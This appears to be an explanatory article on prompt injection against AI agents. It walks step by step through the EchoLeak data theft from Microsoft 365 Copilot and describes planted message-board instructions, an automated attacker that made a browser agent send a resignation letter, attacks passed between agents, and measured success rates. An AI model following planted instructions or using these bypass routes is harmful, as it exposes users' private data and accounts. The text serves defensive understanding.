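An attacker can do the same with sound, using a voicemail, a meeting recording or a video playing near the microphone. In a chained voice system, the spoken instruction becomes part of the transcript, where a filter can at least look for it. With a speech-to-speech model, a filter that reads only a transcript will miss anything the transcription leaves out. People may not hear the instruction at all. In 2017, researchers at Zhejiang University used ultrasound to control voice assistants. A recorded "yes" could also approve a payment if the system doesn't check who is speaking.

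When a model can use tools, a planted instruction can cause damage directly. David C advises developers to assume that an attacker could do anything the model's tools can do.

### Three conditions for stealing data

The programmer Willison (2025) uses the name "lethal trifecta" for three conditions that together make data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out.

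An assistant that reads and answers email meets all three conditions. The mailbox contains private data, anyone who knows the address can send it a message, and the assistant can reply. Removing any one condition would prevent the theft, but each is hard to remove. The assistant can't handle email without access to the mailbox. If it reads only messages from colleagues, a colleague may still forward a stranger's message or lose control of their account. If it can't send mail but can open web pages, it can still send data out by including it in a page's address.

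Other attacks can do damage without access to private data or a way to send it out. For example, an instruction to delete every message from the tax office needs only untrusted content to carry it and a tool that can delete messages.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at the company Aim Security found that an outsider could steal data from it by sending one email, a flaw they named EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack:

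1. The attacker sends an email that reads like ordinary business correspondence, and Microsoft's filter for planted instructions fails to flag it.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question. Retrieval brings the email into the context along with internal documents.
3. Copilot follows the planted instruction and writes an answer containing an image whose web address includes confidential details. A second filter, which should remove outside links, misses this one because of its format.
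4. The employee's app loads the image automatically and so sends out the address with the data in it. The app accepts images only from approved sites, but one approved Microsoft service passes the request on to the attacker's server.

The employee doesn't have to click on anything. The planted instruction also told Copilot not to mention the email, so the employee would have noticed at most a broken image.

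Copilot could not send email, but data could still get out when the app loaded pictures. Someone checking Copilot against the three conditions might have missed this. Each of the three safeguards stopped the simple version of the attack but failed against a variation.

The flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Microsoft said nobody had used it against customers, so the case shows only that such a theft was possible in a widely used product. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports that Microsoft took five months to repair the flaw, trying a fix in April and finding further problems in May. Adir Gruss, a cofounder of Aim Security, called this very slow and said it was partly because the problem was so new.

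### Planted messages on a message board

Attackers can also leave instructions where agents will come across them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which an agent had a browsing task but no internet connection. It could reach only a simulated message board, which OpenAI had filled with messages urging the agent to disclose private information or approve improper access. The user's request did not call for reading or answering them.

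GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading model that summer, engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the planted instructions in 52%. GPT‑6 Astra engaged with it in 27% and never followed the instructions. OpenAI had revised the test repeatedly to provoke this behavior, so the rate in ordinary browsing should be far lower than 52%. But GPT-5.6 Sol was already in wide use, and it was much newer than the version of Copilot that Aim Security had attacked.

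### Training models to rank instructions

Developers train models to rank instructions by source. The developer's come first, then the user's, and text in a file or web page should have no authority of its own. The training examples include conflicts between these sources, and the model learns to follow the higher-ranked source.

This works better when the conflict is between the developer and the user. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, about 0.05% of attacks by users succeeded, compared with 3.77% of attacks hidden in other material, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. For GPT‑6 Astra, OpenAI's figures work out to 0.01% and 0.21%. OpenAI generated these attacks with GPT-Red, an automated attacker that it also used to train the model, so attacks from other people may succeed more often.

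Hidden instructions are probably harder to resist because users often want the model to follow directions in a file. A programmer may ask an agent to install a program using the steps in its README. If one of twelve steps uploads the programmer's passwords, the model has to reject that step and follow the other eleven. All twelve come from the same file, so ranking instructions by source doesn't distinguish the harmful step from the rest.

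### Filters

A filter examines incoming material before the model acts on it. The simplest filters look for known phrases. David C considers this a poor approach because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Anthropic uses what it calls probes, which inspect the results of tool calls and flag content that looks like a planted instruction.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports a test of the probes. Gray Swan, a security company, trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios using earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts at each scenario against Fable 5.1. The probes cut the share of attempts that succeeded from 9.26% to 2.05%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 18 of the 40 scenarios, down from 31 without probes.

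The smaller Claude Sonnet 5 did far better in the same test, where 0.3% of attempts succeeded without probes. A more capable model is therefore not necessarily harder to hijack.

### Automated search for attacks

ChatGPT Atlas is OpenAI's web browser, with an agent that can act in the user's accounts. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains how the company used a language model to search for ways to hijack the agent. The attacking model writes a planted instruction and sends it to a simulator, which runs the browser agent against it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacking model revises and retests the instruction several times before submitting a final version. Reinforcement learning then rewards the attacks that work.

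In one attack it found, an email in the user's inbox contained an instruction to resign. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read that email and sent a resignation letter to the chief executive instead of writing the reply.

OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against the attacks and gave it to all Atlas users. It reports that the search found strategies its human testers had missed. The attacker could also see the agent's full reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't show to outsiders. Still, this kind of training protects best against attacks like the ones the search finds, and OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

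Ranking, filters and attack search all depend on a model responding correctly to text that is new to it. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues found that attacks adapted to each defense could get past most of the published defenses they tested.

### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, starts from the assumption that a model reading untrusted text may be hijacked. Schneier (2025), in *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security*, thought it looked like an important advance. The design uses two models. The first receives only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a program. For "pay the plumber's latest invoice", the program might look like this in simplified form:

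```
email   = find_latest_email(from = "plumber")
invoice = read_attachment(email)
details = second_model("amount and account number", invoice)
pay(account = details.account, amount = details.amount)
```

Ordinary software then runs the program. The second model, which has no tools, reads the invoice and returns the amount and the account number. If the invoice contains an instruction to forward the user's emails, nothing happens, because the program has no line that forwards emails and the first model never reads the invoice.

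The attacker can still change the values. A planted instruction might make the second model return the attacker's account number, and the program would send the payment there. CaMeL therefore records where each value came from and checks it against policies before a tool call. One policy might allow payments only to accounts the user has approved.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL with a recent model, MiMo-v2.5. Without policies, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded. With policies, CaMeL blocked every attack but lost much of its usefulness. The paper also found a flaw in the separation itself. When the user's task was to read a file and follow its instructions, the first model wrote a program that could carry out whatever the file said.

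In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested the design with five models in teams, where a main agent hands parts of the job to specialized ones. On 112 professional tasks, giving each agent CaMeL reduced the share completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

Tasks fail under CaMeL because the first model has to write the whole program before anything has been read. The agent that filed the Lisbon expenses decided to combine two receipts after looking at them, and corrected a category after an error message. A CaMeL program would have needed a branch for each possibility from the start.

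In a separate test with planted instructions, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. Nearly all the successful attacks without CaMeL were against two older models, GPT-4.1 (36.1%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (24.6%). GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so for that model CaMeL had a drawback and no benefit in this test. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution against concluding that GPT-5.5 is safe, because the attacks were fixed in advance and adaptive attackers in larger tests have broken every leading model.

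The remaining 0.2% came from messages between agents. In a demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague. One agent fetched the records, which contained a planted instruction, and the main agent pasted the summary into its request to a third agent. Each agent had CaMeL, but the third treated the whole request, including the planted instruction, as coming from its user, so its program also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. When the researchers made agents pass untrusted text separately from their instructions, no attack succeeded, but the share of tasks completed fell by a further 3.2 points.

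The design is poorly suited to screen control, because an agent normally has to look at the screen before each click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the first model write a program with branches for everything the agent might encounter, such as a cookie notice or a failed click. These programs averaged about 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for tasks with ordinary tools. The strongest models kept at most 57% of their usual performance. An attacker could still steer the agent along a branch that the program already contained. In one test, an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice got the agent to click through to a malicious site.

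### Measured success rates, 2025 and 2026

As a baseline, the table shows the percentage of attacks that ChatGPT agent resisted in OpenAI's July 2025 tests, with two versions of Operator for comparison.

| Attack | ChatGPT agent | Operator (o3) | Operator (4o) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant instructions or theft attempts, text browser | 99.5 | not given | not given |
| Irrelevant instructions, visual browser | 95 | 89 | 82 |
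| Theft of data already in the conversation | 78 | 80 | 75 |
| Theft of data the agent would first have to fetch | 67 | 75 | 58 |

OpenAI tested the model without the monitors and confirmations around it. The model failed a third of the time on the attacks that most resemble real theft, and did worse on them than one version of its predecessor.

By September 2026, leading models did much better. The most useful comparison comes from a benchmark that Gray Swan built from public competitions in which contestants tried to hijack agents (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). It contains about 1,800 attacks that worked on several models. With 15 attempts, the estimated chance of at least one success was 1.0% against Claude Fable 5.1, 4.8% against Claude Opus 5, 8.5% against GPT‑6 Astra, 9.2% against Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reported the figures for its own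 models, and Anthropic reported the rest. The two companies used slightly different sets of attacks and had different safeguards switched on, so small gaps mean little.

Scores also depend on which attacks a test includes. In July, Opus 5 scored 2.0% on Gray Swan's benchmark, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. In September, Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results it reported, and Opus 5's score was more than twice as high. Fable 5.1 let through 0.1% of single attempts on the fixed attacks, but 9.26% in the coding test, where the attacker had trained on the scenarios.

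The number of attempts matters as much as the rate. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each attack has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99 to the power of 100). Real attempts are not independent, because a model that resists one attack tends to resist similar ones. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in late 2025, strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate with 100 would have been 99%.

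An attacker can spread these attempts across many people. The same email can go to a thousand inboxes, and if the agents reading them run on the same model, an email that works on one agent may work on many.

How often attacks succeed also depends on the agent's environment. VentureBeat reported that in February 2026, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a constrained coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, 17.8% of first attempts succeeded without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

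### Tolerable risk or limited access

OpenAI compares prompt injection to online scams, which nobody has eliminated but which don't stop people from using the web. It expects to reduce the problem to a tolerable level, as banks and email companies have done with fraud. Progress since 2025 supports this view. With its safeguards on, Opus 5 resisted attacks in all 129 browser scenarios Anthropic tried. Even if real attacks resemble the tested ones, the true failure rate could still be about 2%.

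David C argues that developers should limit what a hijacked model can do, and should not use a language model where they can't accept the remaining risk. He recommends that a model have no more privileges than the person whose material it is processing, a rule that came out of an exchange between Willison and another programmer, Baibhav Bista. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then summarize it, but not search the rest of the mailbox or send anything. Gruss likewise told Goldman that the lasting fix is to separate trusted instructions from untrusted data.

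The two sides disagree less about how often attacks succeed than about what success rate is acceptable for a given use. A rate of one in a thousand may be acceptable for an agent that compares prices without logging in to anything, but not for one that can move a company's money, because an attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. The case for limiting access is stronger for agents that can do that much harm, since no published test shows a model resisting a determined attacker indefinitely.

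Limits have drawbacks too. The assistant under David C's rule could not check the user's calendar and accept a new client's invitation, a typical errand for an assistant. Someone would have to approve the reply, and might do so out of habit. OpenAI combines the two approaches in its advice to Atlas users, recommending that they keep the agent logged out of accounts it doesn't need and give it a specific task instead of telling it to go through their email and do whatever is necessary.
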